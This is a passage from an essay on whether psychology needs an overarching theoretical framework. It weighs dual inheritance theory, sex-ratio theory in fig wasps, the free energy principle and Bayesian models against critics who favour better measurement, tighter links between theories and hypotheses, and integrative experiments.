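The direction is right, and few people would have thought of the prediction without the model. But the numbers are all well above the predicted ones. Muthukrishna and colleagues attribute the gap to a *prior*, here the participant's own view of the lines. Someone who has just judged line A to be longest will need more persuading to choose line B, but Nakahashi's model allows learners to use either their own information or other people's, not both.

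This explanation is plausible and has some independent support. Mercier and Morin's review of many experiments found that people usually give their own opinion too much weight. *A Bayesian approach to the evolution of social learning* (Perreault, Moya and Boyd, 2012) had already combined individual and social learning in a model. But Muthukrishna and colleagues brought in the prior after seeing the mismatch, and didn't calculate how large it should be. One could test the idea by hiding the lines from some participants, whose midpoints should then fall to about 1/*N*.

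A second experiment with the same people went less well. It had only two lines per round, and the computer replaced up to 40% of the other participants' choices with random ones, after warning everyone how likely this was. Muthukrishna and colleagues expected a stronger conformist bias when there was more noise, since random errors rarely produce a large majority. Instead the bias was weakest at the highest noise level and about the same at the other levels. Larger rewards seemed to strengthen it, but the trend could have been due to chance. The researchers suggested several reasons for the noise result, including that people are bad at reasoning about probabilities. They also admitted that they had inferred the prediction by considering two models together, without formally modelling this kind of error, which is the sort of informal reasoning the potato puzzle was supposed to warn against.

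### Is it conformity in the strict sense?

With two options, the fitted curve gives a 59% chance of adopting a line that 80% of the others chose. The analysis left out everyone who kept their first choice, so the 59% mostly describes people who had initially disagreed with the majority. It is below the majority's share, which on its own would suggest that people were less than conformist. But if 80% of participants favoured the line from the start and 59% of the rest switched to it, about 92% would end up choosing it. This is above the majority's share, although most of those people had chosen the line on their own judgment, without copying anyone.

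Neither figure quite matches the models, which describe a learner who has no opinion yet. Muthukrishna and colleagues report that 97% of participants in the experiment with several options were conformist to some degree. They got this figure by measuring how steep each person's curve was and assuming that its midpoint was where the theory put it, although the combined data had placed it much higher. A steep curve with a high midpoint can lie below the majority's share throughout. The evidence for strict conformity is much stronger with six options, where the fitted curve gives a 99.95% chance of adopting a line that 80% of others chose.

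Outside the laboratory, the evidence is weaker. In *Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity*, Claidière, Bowler and Whiten (2012) invited visitors at Edinburgh Zoo to write or draw answers on cards to questions about the zoo's research centre, with a small prize for the best. Over 35 sessions of 40 cards each, they varied the share of written cards on display from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points. Visitors were more likely to write when more of the cards on display were written, but the relationship was close to a straight line. Claidière and colleagues had expected the theory to predict an S-shaped curve, because visitors didn't know what would win. A defender of the theory could reply that many visitors, often children, probably enjoyed drawing and cared little about the prize. Muthukrishna and colleagues make a similar point about two other negative studies,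 which had no right answer and no reward for accuracy.

Mercier and Morin reviewed this literature in 2019, including both laboratory studies above, and found no decisive support for the S-shaped curve over a straight line. They also found none for the opposite curve, which some social psychologists defend and in which majorities have slightly less influence than their share.

Researchers also disagree about whether an S-shaped curve is evidence of conformist bias. Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2016), in *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures*, simulated groups of 100 individuals and found such curves without conformist bias, both when everyone preferred the same option and when everyone copied at random from the same few individuals, who tend to be more alike than the whole population. Smaldino, Aplin and Farine (2018), in *Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves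 Are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission*, traced the curve under a shared preference to the way the simulations began. Every run started with an even split, so the lower half of the graph came from runs in which one option was popular and the upper half from runs in which the other was. Each half was a straight line, and together they looked like an S. This explanation seems convincing, at least for shared preferences.

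The dispute matters most for studies of wild animals, where researchers often have to infer a learning rule from the whole group's behaviour. Dubois (2026) gives another reason for caution in *The illusion of conformity*. Simulated animals that learned only by trial and error still settled on their group's original average behaviour in 28% of cases, for example because predators picked out the odd ones. Laboratory studies of humans can track each person's choices, and Acerbi and colleagues accept that some of these studies show a real conformist bias. They doubt that it is common in daily life, where people can't simply read everyone else's choices off a screen.

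There is also some doubt about what the bias explains. *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors* uses the Amish as an example of a group that stays distinct from its neighbours, and predicts that norm reinforcement, rather than conformity, sustains such differences.

### Scoring the theory

Of the five requirements for a framework, dual inheritance theory best meets the requirement to work out in advance where a finding should hold. It predicts that people will copy majorities more when they are unsure and when there are more options. Efferson, Lalive and colleagues (2016), in *The Evolution of Facultative Conformity Based on Similarity*, add that conformity benefits a learner only if the same behaviour is best for her and for those she watches. A diner with a nut allergy, for example, shouldn't order whatever is most popular. Morgan and colleagues could also explain why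 Asch's participants resisted the majority so often, since the task was easy and the participants were presumably confident. However, Morgan and colleagues offered this explanation long after Asch's results were known.

The theory also separates expected results from surprising ones. People need a 75% majority before they are as likely as not to switch, and this needs explaining only because the theory predicts a lower number. The noise result was surprising for the same reason.

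Dual inheritance theory has a mixed record of ruling out hypotheses. Its individual models make predictions precise enough to test, and some have failed. But when a model fails, researchers can add a prior or attribute the failure to participants' poor grasp of probability, and keep the framework. The models also make conflicting predictions. Morgan and colleagues note that some predict conformity will evolve under a broad range of conditions, while others predict that selection will work against it because it hinders the build-up of culture. Evidence for or against conformity would therefore count against some models, but hardly against the theory as a whole.

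The theory does well at deriving predictions from shared premises and linking findings across domains wherever people learn from each other. Morgan and colleagues found that people copied successful performers in much the same way as nine-spined sticklebacks do, a connection few social psychologists would have looked for. The number-of-options model links conformity to research on choice. It implies that shoppers facing 24 jams will pay more attention to which jam other people buy than shoppers facing six will. But this doesn't settle whether they will buy any jam, which was the question in the original experiment.

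### Memory, perception and attention

Muthukrishna and Henrich list many topics that their approach could inform, including persuasion, stereotypes, cooperation, conflict between groups, motivation, language and intelligence. These topics cover a good part of social and developmental psychology. The list does not include memory or attention, and Muthukrishna and Henrich say that the study of perception has productive frameworks of its own.

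The theory can contribute to these fields when culture changes how people think, as when learning to read alters how the brain processes faces. It might also predict whose behaviour people attend to and remember. But it doesn't explain how memory stores anything, why attention is limited, or how the eye and brain recover depth from a flat image. Knowing all the models of cultural evolution wouldn't help someone solve Newell's puzzle about listening with two ears, for example.

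Even some specialists in cultural evolution think its models focus too much on learning from others. *Beyond social learning* (2021) argues that this focus distracts researchers from other mechanisms that shape culture. If so, the theory may need more premises before it can explain culture fully, let alone the rest of psychology.

Dual inheritance theory doesn't help much with the study of old-age words and slow walking either, though Muthukrishna and Henrich use that study to show what is wrong with psychology. People learn stereotypes from their culture, so the effect, if there were one, might differ between countries with different ideas about old age. But the theory's models of copying don't imply anything about whether thinking about a stereotype should change how fast people walk. Knowing the theory in 1996 would not have given a psychologist any more reason to doubt the result.

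## How much can a very broad framework rule out?

Muthukrishna and Henrich want psychologists to have an overarching theoretical framework, as biologists have in evolution. Research on sex ratios gives the best reason to think that natural selection can rule things out, even though it has to account for organisms as different as peacocks, tapeworms and oak trees.

### Half sons, half daughters

In most species, about half of the young are male. This looks wasteful where one male can fertilise many females, since a population with fewer males would grow faster. The geneticist Ronald Fisher explained the even split in 1930, and Hamilton (1967) set out the explanation step by step.

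Suppose 20 males and 80 females produce 320 offspring. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so the males average 320 ÷ 20 = 16 offspring each and the females 320 ÷ 80 = 4. If these proportions persist, a mother of four sons can expect 64 grandchildren, while a mother of four daughters can expect 16. Genes that make parents produce more sons therefore spread, and males become more common. The advantage of having sons shrinks as the sex ratio evens out and disappears once the sexes are equally common. If males outnumber females, daughters produce more grandchildren on average, and the ratio moves back towards equality.

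The argument holds even if a few males father all the young, because the average number of young per son stays the same. Strictly, it predicts equal total effort on sons and daughters, so if a son takes twice as much effort to raise as a daughter, there should be half as many sons.

This argument implies that parents should not keep producing far more daughters than sons in a large population that mates freely and in which sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, even if doing so would benefit the species. Hamilton found some support for this in bark beetles. In one group, a male digs a chamber and attracts up to eight females, yet about half of the young are male, and many males seem to die without mating. By contrast, in a species whose young mate with their siblings before they leave home, only 21 of 196 beetles were male.

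### Hamilton's wasps

Fisher assumed that males compete for mates across the whole population, but males of the second kind of beetle don't. Hamilton worked out the share of sons to expect when males compete only with the males they grew up with. In his model, *n* unrelated mothers lay their eggs in the same place, their offspring mate there, and only the daughters leave. The share of sons should then be (*n* − 1)/2*n*, which is 25% for two mothers and 37.5% for four, and approaches 50% as *n* grows. For a single mother the formula gives zero, which Hamilton took to mean just enough sons to fertilise her daughters, since any others would only compete with their brothers.

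One can check the figure for two mothers with some arithmetic. Suppose each lays 100 eggs, which become 25 sons and 75 daughters. Each mother's sons fertilise half of the 150 daughters in the group, so her genes have 75 + 75 = 150 routes into the next generation. If one mother switches to 50 sons, she has only 50 daughters. Her sons are now two thirds of the males and fertilise about 83 of the 125 females, so her total drops to 133. If she switches to 10 sons instead, her total drops to about 137.

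Fig wasps are a good test because mothers usually die inside the fig where they lay their eggs, so researchers can count them. According to *Interference Competition and High Temperatures Reduce the Virulence of Fig Wasps*, the typical share of males is about 10% with one mother, 25% with two and 40% with four. Few predictions in psychology match observations as closely as the predicted sex ratios match these figures.

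The theory fits less well under a more careful comparison. Greeff and Kjellberg (2022), in *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems*, reviewed 36 sets of data on 25 species. The share of males nearly always rose with the number of mothers, as the theory predicts. But inbreeding makes wasp mothers more closely related to their daughters than to their sons, which lowers the predicted share of males. For instance, where two mothers per fig is typical, the prediction for two mothers falls from 25% to about 21%. Compared with these corrected predictions, broods from two mothers had on average 1.5 percentage points too few males, and broods from three had 4.3 points too few. The models give no testable number for single mothers. Greeff and Kjellberg conclude that biologists have exaggerated how well the theory fits. Hamilton reacted similarly to his own fig wasps,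 writing that "either the facts are misleading or the theory needs to be modified".

Part of the pattern also has a simpler explanation, which is that fig wasps lay most of their sons first. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2015), in *Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps*, killed mothers with ether after an hour and found that 66% to 70% of their offspring were male, compared with 14% to 21% for mothers that lived out their lives. When several mothers crowd into a fig, each lays fewer eggs, and the eggs she doesn't lay are mainly daughters, so the share of males rises without any wasp responding to the number of rivals. This can't explain the whole pattern, because Greeff and Kjellberg list 13 species in which mothers lay a greater number of sons when other mothers are present.

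Hamilton's model got the sex ratios of *Melittobia* wasps badly wrong. These wasps lay their eggs on the pupae of other wasps and bees, and only 1% to 5% of their offspring are male, however many mothers share a pupa. *Inexplicably female-biased sex ratios in Melittobia wasps* (2014) calls this behaviour "scandalous" and reports that females who produced 10% or 20% sons did better than those with the usual ratio. Iritani, West and Abe (2021), in *Cooperative interactions among females can lead to even more extraordinary sex ratios*, added cooperation between females to the model. This brought the prediction closer to the observed ratios, but it still included too many males.

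JST's *A story of amazing cooperation!* (2021) describes how Abe and other colleagues found a better answer by studying the wasps in the wild. DNA tests showed that mothers that had only moved to a nearby pupa laid next to relatives, while those that had flown far laid next to strangers and produced more sons. A mother gains little when her sons outcompete her sister's, because her sister's sons carry many of the same genes. The laboratory wasps in earlier experiments never flew, and they laid few sons whether their companions were sisters or strangers. The wasps therefore apparently adjust how many sons they lay according to whether they have travelled.

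Abe's team measured how closely the wasps were related, and could have found that they were all unrelated. That distinguishes this case from the work on conformity, where researchers added a prior when the midpoints came out too high, although a sceptic could say that biologists similarly saved the theory by dropping an assumption.

### What natural selection alone permits

None of these numbers follows from natural selection alone. Fisher also needed the fact that every animal gets half its genes from each parent, and the assumption that mating is open to the whole population. Hamilton changed that assumption and got a different number.

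Hamilton also showed that the sex ratio favoured by selection depends on which gene controls it. A father passes his Y chromosome only to his sons, so a mutant Y that produced only sons would keep spreading even as females disappeared. Starting with one such male in a thousand and assuming two offspring per female, Hamilton expected less than one female to be left by the fifteenth generation. In a species whose young mate only within small groups, a gene on the Y chromosome would favour a male share of (*n* − 1)/*n*, where *n* is the number of mothers in each group. With two mothers, that is 50% instead of 25%. Natural selection is therefore consistent with equal numbers of each sex, with almost no males, and with a population that drives itself extinct by producing only males.

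The best sex ratio can also depend on where the young settle. Chokechaipaisarn and Gardner (2022), in *Density-dependent dispersal promotes female-biased sex allocation in viscous populations*, consider females that sometimes stay at home after mating. In the simplest model, this doesn't change the best sex ratio, because two effects cancel exactly. Neighbours become more closely related, which favours daughters, but daughters also compete with one another for places to breed. If females are more likely to leave when their home is crowded, the effect of competition vanishes and mothers should produce even more daughters. Knowing only that wasps had evolved wouldn't be enough to predict either result.

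The general principle still rules some things out. Darwin wrote that if any part of one species had been formed exclusively for the good of another, "it would annihilate my theory". Biologists applying the principle must also measure success by copies of genes in later generations, so they can't invent a new measure for every species. But the principle alone doesn't rule out the Precambrian rabbit, since animals could have evolved in many other sequences.

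This matters for psychology because "humans evolved" is an equally broad premise. Nettle and Scott-Phillips (2023), in *Is a non-evolutionary psychology possible?*, describe how biologists divide the problem of surviving and reproducing into parts and build *middle-level models* of each part. One models the trade-off between starving and being eaten. A small bird that carries more fat is safer on a cold night but slower when a hawk attacks, so it should store more fat when food is unreliable and less when there are more hawks. This prediction can be tested and could be wrong, and most of the constraint comes from models at this level. Similarly, the 1/*N* prediction about conformity came from one particular model, not from dual inheritance theory as a whole. Psychologists who adopted an evolutionary framework would still have to do most of the work of building models for their own topics.

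### Stories about adaptation

Without such models, it is easy to explain too much. In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin accused their colleagues of dividing animals into separate traits and inventing a story about what each trait was for. If one story failed, they tried another, and they rarely considered that the trait might have no purpose. Gould and Lewontin compared such traits to the spandrels of St Mark's Basilica in Venice, the tapering triangular spaces between the rounded arches that support its main dome. Any dome on four such arches leaves these spaces, but the mosaics in them fit so well that a visitor might think the architect designed the spaces to hold them. Traits can likewise be by-products of other traits. They can also spread by chance.

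One of Gould and Lewontin's examples was a study of mountain bluebirds. The researcher placed a stuffed male near two nests, once before the females laid their eggs and twice afterwards. The resident males attacked it most the first time, and the researcher reasoned that this was adaptive because a rival can no longer father the chicks once the eggs are laid. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males may simply have learned that the intruder was a fake. The obvious test was to show a stuffed bird to some males for the first time after the eggs were laid. They added that another team had failed to confirm the finding in eastern bluebirds.

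Their opponents had two good arguments. Ernst Mayr argued in 1983 that biologists have to look for adaptive explanations first, since nobody can directly prove that a trait is due to chance. John Maynard Smith had argued in 1978 that a biologist who tests a model of an optimal trait is testing the model's specific assumptions, such as what the animal can do and what it gains by doing it, rather than whether nature optimises.

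The sex-ratio research supports both sides. Greeff and Kjellberg discuss about ten explanations for why fig wasps produce too many daughters, which is the sort of list that Gould and Lewontin complained about. But evidence already counts against some of them. For example, many fig wasps carry *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that skews sex ratios towards females in other insects, but species with and without it have similar sex ratios. The tendency to lay sons first is close to a spandrel, because it may have evolved for a lone mother and raises the share of males in a crowded fig as a side effect.

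A popular explanation of obesity holds that sugar and fat were scarce for our ancestors, so humans never evolved any limit on their appetite for either. Nettle and Scott-Phillips reject this for two reasons. Scientists have known for decades about mechanisms that regulate how much sugar people eat. Obesity in Western countries also mainly affects the poor, especially poor women, while people who can afford any food they like are more often slim. Nettle and Scott-Phillips prefer the idea that the body stores more fat when food is unreliable, as the small bird should. Both explanations are evolutionary, so the evidence against the first doesn't count against the evolutionary framework.

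The philosopher Subrena Smith argued in 2020 that evolutionary psychologists have no way to justify their claims about the causes of present behaviour, and ancestral minds are certainly hard to study. *Did a philosopher make evolutionary psychology impossible?* (2020), a post on the biologist's blog Why Evolution Is True, replies that her argument applies only to an extreme form of the field, and that evolution plausibly does explain parental care and concern for relatives. Nettle and Scott-Phillips add that evolutionary psychologists mostly want to know how the mind works today. The assumptions they need about the past are often as safe as the existence of gravity, predators and two sexes. This answer is fair for hypotheses about present mechanisms, but less so for those that depend on how our ancestors lived.

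### Is psychology already evolutionary?

Nettle and Scott-Phillips make the more surprising claim that psychologists have had an evolutionary framework all along. Almost every account of the mind assumes that its parts do something useful. Vision helps people find their way around, and even Freud's superego helps them live together without constant conflict. Organs and mental abilities have such functions only because they evolved by natural selection or, like reading, were learned using abilities that evolved for other purposes. A psychologist who talks about the function of memory therefore relies on evolution, even without mentioning it.

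Nettle and Scott-Phillips think explicit evolutionary reasoning will help psychologists at some points, and more in some fields than in others. They don't conclude that psychologists should talk about evolution all the time, because biologists don't either. Most biologists try to find out how some mechanism works by the usual cycle of hypothesis and test, with evolution in the background. Nettle and Scott-Phillips also compare evolution with quantum mechanics, which no psychological theory may contradict but which hardly ever helps a psychologist choose between two theories. They think evolution is more useful because psychologists constantly ask what problem a mental process solves.

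If they are right, psychology was already implicitly evolutionary when researchers published all those findings that failed to replicate, so sharing a broad premise wasn't enough to prevent the failures. Muthukrishna and Henrich could answer that an unstated premise doesn't help, and that they want researchers to derive hypotheses from it. But researchers who state the premise can still disagree. Nettle and Scott-Phillips mention two groups who share all the main commitments of evolutionary psychology and offer competing explanations of how people reason in the same laboratory tasks. They describe evolutionary psychology as a framework for generating and improving theories, which falls short of a way to decide between them.

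### Minimising surprise

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free energy principle* is broader still. According to the principle, anything that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings, from a cell to a person, behaves as if it were minimising a quantity called free energy.

In this theory, the *surprise* of an observation is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the organism's model of the world gives to it. An observation with a probability of one half has a surprise of 0.69, and one with a probability of 1% has a surprise of 4.6. An organism can't usually calculate this directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. Free energy is easier to calculate and is never smaller than surprise:

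free energy = surprise + error

The error, which is zero or more, measures how far the organism's beliefs about the causes are from the best beliefs it could have given the evidence. The organism can reduce free energy by changing its beliefs or by acting so that it senses what it expected. Someone who expects to be warm but feels cold can conclude that winter has come, or put on a coat.

A well-known objection to the free energy principle is that people who minimise surprise should look for a dark, silent room and stay there, where nothing surprising would ever happen. Friston and others have answered that surprise depends on what a creature expects. Humans expect to eat, move around and see other people, so a dark room would soon become very surprising to them. This answers the objection, but it also shows why critics think the principle can fit any behaviour. One can say that a monk who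 spends years in a dark cell expected solitude, and that an explorer who leaves a comfortable home expected adventure.

Friston accepts that no observation could refute the free energy principle, and compares it to the principle of stationary action in physics. Physicists don't test that principle on its own either. They combine it with a description of a particular system, such as a pendulum, and test the resulting equations. On this view, one should judge the free energy principle by the models built with it.

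One of the main models is *predictive coding*, in which higher areas of the brain predict the signals from lower areas, and the lower areas send back only the errors. This model could be wrong, for instance if cells that are supposed to signal errors respond just as strongly to what the brain expected. But Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published an influential version of it in 1999, several years before Friston proposed the principle, so it isn't clear how much credit the principle deserves. Nettle and Scott-Phillips discuss a 2021 model by Theriault and two colleagues, who suggest that prediction errors use up the body's energy. People who follow arbitrary conventions are easier for others to predict, get more predictable reactions in return, and so save energy. This explains why societies should have many customs with no other purpose. The explanation depends on a claim about metabolism that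 physiologists could test, but that doesn't follow from the principle.

The comparison with physics is reasonable but limited. Physicists can measure a pendulum's mass and length before they predict its swing, but a person's expectations are much harder to measure, and theorists often infer them from the behaviour they want to explain.

### Can Bayesian models explain any answer?

Bayesian models of cognition describe perception, learning and reasoning as combining evidence with a prior according to the rules of probability. Supporters have called this approach a "unifying framework" for nearly everything the mind does. But Nettle and Scott-Phillips note that in practice, researchers build a separate model for each task.

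Suppose someone expects a parcel to weigh 10 kg, but it feels like 14 kg when they lift it. If the expectation and the lift are equally reliable, the best estimate is 12 kg. If the person says 11 kg, a researcher can conclude that the expectation was three times as reliable as the lift. An answer of 13 kg would imply the reverse. Even 9 kg could be optimal for someone who loses more by guessing too high than too low. Without other evidence about the person's priors and goals, no answer would count against the model.

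When people lift two objects of equal weight but different size, the smaller one feels heavier. A simple Bayesian model predicts the opposite, because people expect larger objects to weigh more, and that expectation should make the larger one feel heavier. Researchers at first called the illusion "anti-Bayesian". In 2016 another team showed that a Bayesian model could produce it if people also have expectations about how an object's density varies with its size. This explanation may be correct, but it means the illusion no longer counts against the Bayesian approach.

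The psychologists Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis made this criticism in "Bayesian just-so stories in psychology and neuroscience" (2012). They argued that modellers adjust priors and goals after seeing the data, and seldom check whether a non-Bayesian model would do as well. Thomas Griffiths and three colleagues replied that Bayesian modelling is a framework, so it can't be true or false in the way a particular model can. They said people should judge it by whether it leads to good models. Friston and Maynard Smith gave essentially the same answer.

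Bayesians have a better record than Friston because they can sometimes fix the prior in advance. In 2006 Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people to predict how long a man would live, given his current age, and how much a film would earn in total, given its earnings so far. They took the priors from actual records of lifespans and earnings, so they couldn't choose them to match the answers. The typical guesses were close to optimal in most cases, although people overestimated how long pharaohs reigned. In 2008 another team found that people who remembered only a couple of examples each could produce much the same pattern on average. So the result doesn't prove that individuals have accurate priors, but the prediction could easily have failed.

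### Forbidding and redescribing

A very broad framework can still be useful, as natural selection is. Its usefulness depends more on how researchers set the adjustable parts of their models. A framework rules out results when researchers have to set these parts using evidence other than the result they want to explain, and some possible results would then contradict the model. If they can instead choose the settings afterwards to fit whatever happened, the framework only redescribes the results.

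Hamilton's models rule out many possible results because biologists can count the mothers in a fig and measure how closely they are related. Biologists also use relatedness to predict which animals will help each other, so a value chosen to make one model fit may make another model's predictions wrong. Nobody had measured the prior in the conformity experiment, so it was closer to a redescription of the result.

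The same framework can be used to predict behavior or only to redescribe it. Redescription has some value, because Bayesian notation, for instance, makes it easier to see where two models disagree. But if a psychologist sees a man sitting contentedly in a dark room and concludes that he must have expected to, the conclusion adds nothing to the observation. If the psychologist had measured the man's expectations a week earlier and used them to predict how long he would stay, the man could have proved the theory wrong by leaving earlier than predicted.

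## Could psychology progress without a single framework?

If psychologists rule out hypotheses mainly by using middle-level models, they might be able to build good models of memory, conformity or depression without first agreeing on a framework for all of them. Several critics accept that psychology's theories are weak but don't think the lack of a framework is the main reason.

### Facts before theories

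Eronen and Bringmann (2021), in *The Theory Crisis in Psychology*, argue that good psychological theories are rare because they are extremely hard to build. Researchers first need robust phenomena, meaning regularities detectable in several independent ways. They also need valid measures and some knowledge of what causes what. Before he published, Darwin had robust evidence from fossils, island birds and the breeding of pigeons and cattle, and his theory had to fit all of it. Astronomers had centuries of records of the planets' movements, and Ptolemy's model lasted so long partly because it was very hard to think of another that fitted those records as well.

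Their main example from psychology is ego depletion, the claim that self-control draws on a limited resource, so someone who has just resisted a plate of cookies will do worse on a difficult puzzle. Hundreds of studies seemed to support it. Then a 2016 project in many laboratories found a difference of only d = 0.04 between people who had just used self-control and people who hadn't. At that size, a random person from the group that did better would outscore a random person from the other group about 51% of the time.

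The measures were poor too. Nobody had clearly defined self-control, and when researchers finally checked a popular task for depleting it, crossing out letters according to complicated rules, they found no sign that it did. Even a large effect would have been hard to interpret, because resisting cookies may also annoy people or reduce their motivation. Eronen and Bringmann call manipulations that change several mental states at once "fat-handed". Deriving ego depletion from sound evolutionary premises would not have solved any of these problems.

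*Less Theory, More Observation* (2025) recommends that psychologists spend more time describing what people do. In one study it discusses, researchers recorded how much of a toddler's view each toy filled as the child played. Any pattern they noticed would need testing on new data.

Muthukrishna and Henrich could reply that researchers could record endless things and need a theory to choose among them. Darwin wrote that an observation must be for or against some view to be useful. Many Labs 2, a large replication project, shows what can go wrong. It compared samples from WEIRD and less WEIRD places and found no significant difference in how well findings replicated. But Gervais (2021), in *Practical Methodological Reform Needs Good Theory*, points out that the project's scoring put English-speaking students at a lavish university in the United Arab Emirates on the poor and less educated side.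 A better theory of culture might have prevented that error.

Still, an idea of what to look for can be much narrower than a general theory of human behaviour. Darwin began collecting before he had thought of natural selection, so Eronen and Bringmann seem right that the facts came before the theory. But their own examples suggest that facts aren't enough. Confirmation bias and people's preference for things they have seen before are robust phenomena, but the theories that explain such phenomena remain much more controversial than the phenomena themselves.

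### Tying theories to their tests

In *Addressing the theory crisis in psychology*, Oberauer and Lewandowsky (2019) argue that the problem lies in the step from a theory to its hypotheses. They invent a theory, modelled on real research, that bodily movements call up abstract ideas which influence people's judgments. A researcher asks some participants to leap over a gap in the laboratory floor, and predicts that this "leap of faith" will raise their scores on a religiosity questionnaire. The prediction follows only if the idea of a leap of faith is tied to physical leaping, if one leap keeps the idea active for a few minutes, and if the idea changes how people answer questions about religion. If each of these independently had an even chance of being true, all three would hold only one time in eight. A negative result would therefore be very weak evidence against the theory.

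Some memory theories are much easier to test. According to these theories, people use the time when something happened as a cue for recalling it. If so, people should confuse neighbouring word pairs from a list more often than distant ones, and they do. One of these theories, SIMPLE, also implies that people recall less after a longer delay, but researchers published evidence against that prediction in 2004.

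Oberauer and Lewandowsky calculate how much this matters, using invented numbers. They assume that each theory has a 50% chance of being true, that each study has the error rates used earlier, and that a hypothesis is a fifth as likely to be true if the theory behind it is false.

| | Loose link: a true theory makes the hypothesis 10% likely | Tight link: a true theory makes the hypothesis certain |
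|---|---|---|
| Share of positive results that are real | 51% | 96% |
| Probability of the theory after a negative result | 48% | 20% |

They recommend that researchers demand stronger evidence when the link is loose. Cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 0.5% would then raise the share of real results from 51% to 91%. The same change helps little when the link is tight, and researchers usually learn more from testing a second prediction than from repeating the first study.

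Psychologists can make these repairs one theory at a time, without first connecting a theory of memory to a theory of conformity. Muthukrishna and Henrich could object that the 50% starting probability was arbitrary and that a framework would help to set it. But a theory's record can also justify a good starting probability, as it did for the memory theories. Muthukrishna and Henrich could also point out that SIMPLE explains nothing outside memory. How much that matters depends on how much memory is involved in the other topics.

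### What equations leave open

Oberauer and Lewandowsky think the best way to tighten the link is to write theories as computer models. Many other reformers, including Muthukrishna and Henrich, agree. Oude Maatman (2025), in *Psychology’s Theory Crisis, and why formal modelling cannot solve it*, argues that this won't be enough because data alone don't settle what to believe, a problem called *underdetermination*. A successful prediction doesn't prove a theory, since other theories may predict the same result, and a failed prediction doesn't refute it, since an auxiliary assumption may be at fault. Equations help much more with the first problem than with the second, because fewer rival theories will predict the same number than the same direction.

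Suppose a theory of stress and memory consists of one equation:

words recalled = 20 − 0.5 × stress

Researchers ask students to give a speech and find that their cortisol, a hormone, rises by 8 units. If one unit of cortisol corresponds to one unit of stress, the equation predicts that the students will recall 0.5 × 8 = 4 fewer words. They recall only half a word fewer, so the equation looks badly wrong. But perhaps stress is a feeling rather than a state of the body, and these students, who give speeches every week, felt only 1 unit more stressed than usual. Then the equation predicts a drop of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 words, which matches the result. The same data can refute or support the equation depending on what "stress" means, and the equation doesn't define it. The researchers could also attribute the mismatch in the first case to the word list rather than the equation.

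Oude Maatman concludes that psychologists have to say clearly what they are talking about and find out how to measure it before they formalise anything. He fears that the mathematics will otherwise distract them from the measurements.

He is right that equations don't remove auxiliary assumptions, but they do make it harder to explain away a failed prediction. Anyone who claims that the students felt only 1 unit more stressed has to accept what the same equation implies for the next group. A colleague can ask those students how stressed they feel and predict how many words they will forget. The claim that stress impairs memory is too vague to predict a number.

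Part of Oude Maatman's argument supports Muthukrishna and Henrich. He thinks that without background assumptions about what minds are and how they work, researchers have almost no grounds for choosing between different equations for the same theory. But he means assumptions about questions such as whether thinking is a kind of computation. Dual inheritance theory doesn't answer those questions or settle whether stress is a feeling.

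### Are effects the right thing to explain?

In 1988 psychologists asked people to hold a pencil in their mouths in a way that used the muscles for smiling. These people found cartoons funnier, which seemed to confirm Darwin's idea that facial expressions feed back into emotions. A later replication found no effect. Another study then suggested that filming the participants in the replication had made the effect disappear.

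Feest (2024) uses this case in *What is the Replication Crisis a Crisis Of?* to argue that psychologists concentrate too much on single effects. They want to understand emotion, a capacity of the whole person that appears in many different effects depending on the surroundings. A better theory of emotion might not have led anyone to expect the camera to matter, because awareness of being filmed isn't obviously part of emotion. Feest therefore wants psychologists to study how behaviour changes with context as a subject in its own right, instead of treating context only as a nuisance to control.

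This is good advice, but researchers could also use it to excuse any failed replication. The camera explanation needs more evidence. In 2022 a project with 3,878 participants in 19 countries found that people felt somewhat happier when they copied a smile or deliberately moved their faces into one, but the results for the pencil method were inconclusive. So Darwin's idea may be right even if the famous experiment was a poor test of it. Muthukrishna and Henrich want theories to specify in advance which contexts matter. A theory of how people behave when others are watching might have identified the camera as relevant, but apparently nobody used one to predict its effect before the replication failed.

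Psychologists also use theories for different purposes. In *Cognitive Metascience*, Miłkowski (2023) distinguishes theories that classify phenomena, suggest hypotheses, predict new data or explain why something happens, and argues that each kind needs its own standards. Signal detection theory, the one named most often in *Psychological Science* articles, is valuable largely because it predicts data well. Rejecting it because it wasn't derived from evolution would make little sense. Muthukrishna and Henrich accept this for practical problems. Their five requirements suit explanatory theories, and a psychiatrist's classification of disorders could fail most of them and still be useful.

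A more pessimistic view is that no reform will help much. *There Is No Theory Crisis in Psychological Science* argues that psychological theories will always fall short of the usual scientific standards because the topics are so complex, so "crisis" is the wrong word for a problem that isn't temporary. Theories of some topics, such as why a particular marriage fails, may always fall short, but the memory theories show that this isn't true of every topic.

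### Mapping the possible experiments

Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature*, return to Newell's complaint that experiments don't add up. They discuss a century of research on whether groups do better than the same number of people working alone. In some studies groups did better because members shared the work and corrected one another's mistakes, and in others they did worse because members slacked off or quarrelled. The experiments also differed in the task, group size, rewards and time allowed. Since nobody planned them to be comparable, later reviewers can't work out which of these differences mattered.

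Almaatouq and colleagues propose *integrative experiments*. Researchers list all the ways experiments on a question could differ, treat each as a dimension of a space, and run experiments at many points in that space. They then look for theories that predict the results at points they haven't yet tried.

Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2026), in *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games*, did this on a large scale. In a typical public goods game, four players have 20 coins each and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by, say, 1.6 and divides it equally. Each coin in the pot returns 0.4 coins to every player, so the giver loses 0.6 coins while the group gains 0.6. In some versions, players can also pay to punish those who give little. If a player spends 1 coin to take 3 from another, the group loses 4 coins,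 and it gains overall only if the punishment leads players to contribute about 7 more coins.

The team varied 14 features of such games across 360 conditions, with 7,100 participants. Punishment raised the players' welfare by as much as 43% in some games and lowered it by as much as 44% in others. The question of whether punishment helps therefore has no single answer, like the question of whether people like having more options. Rand (2026), one of the researchers, reported that the team's models predicted the effect of punishment in new experiments better than human forecasters did.

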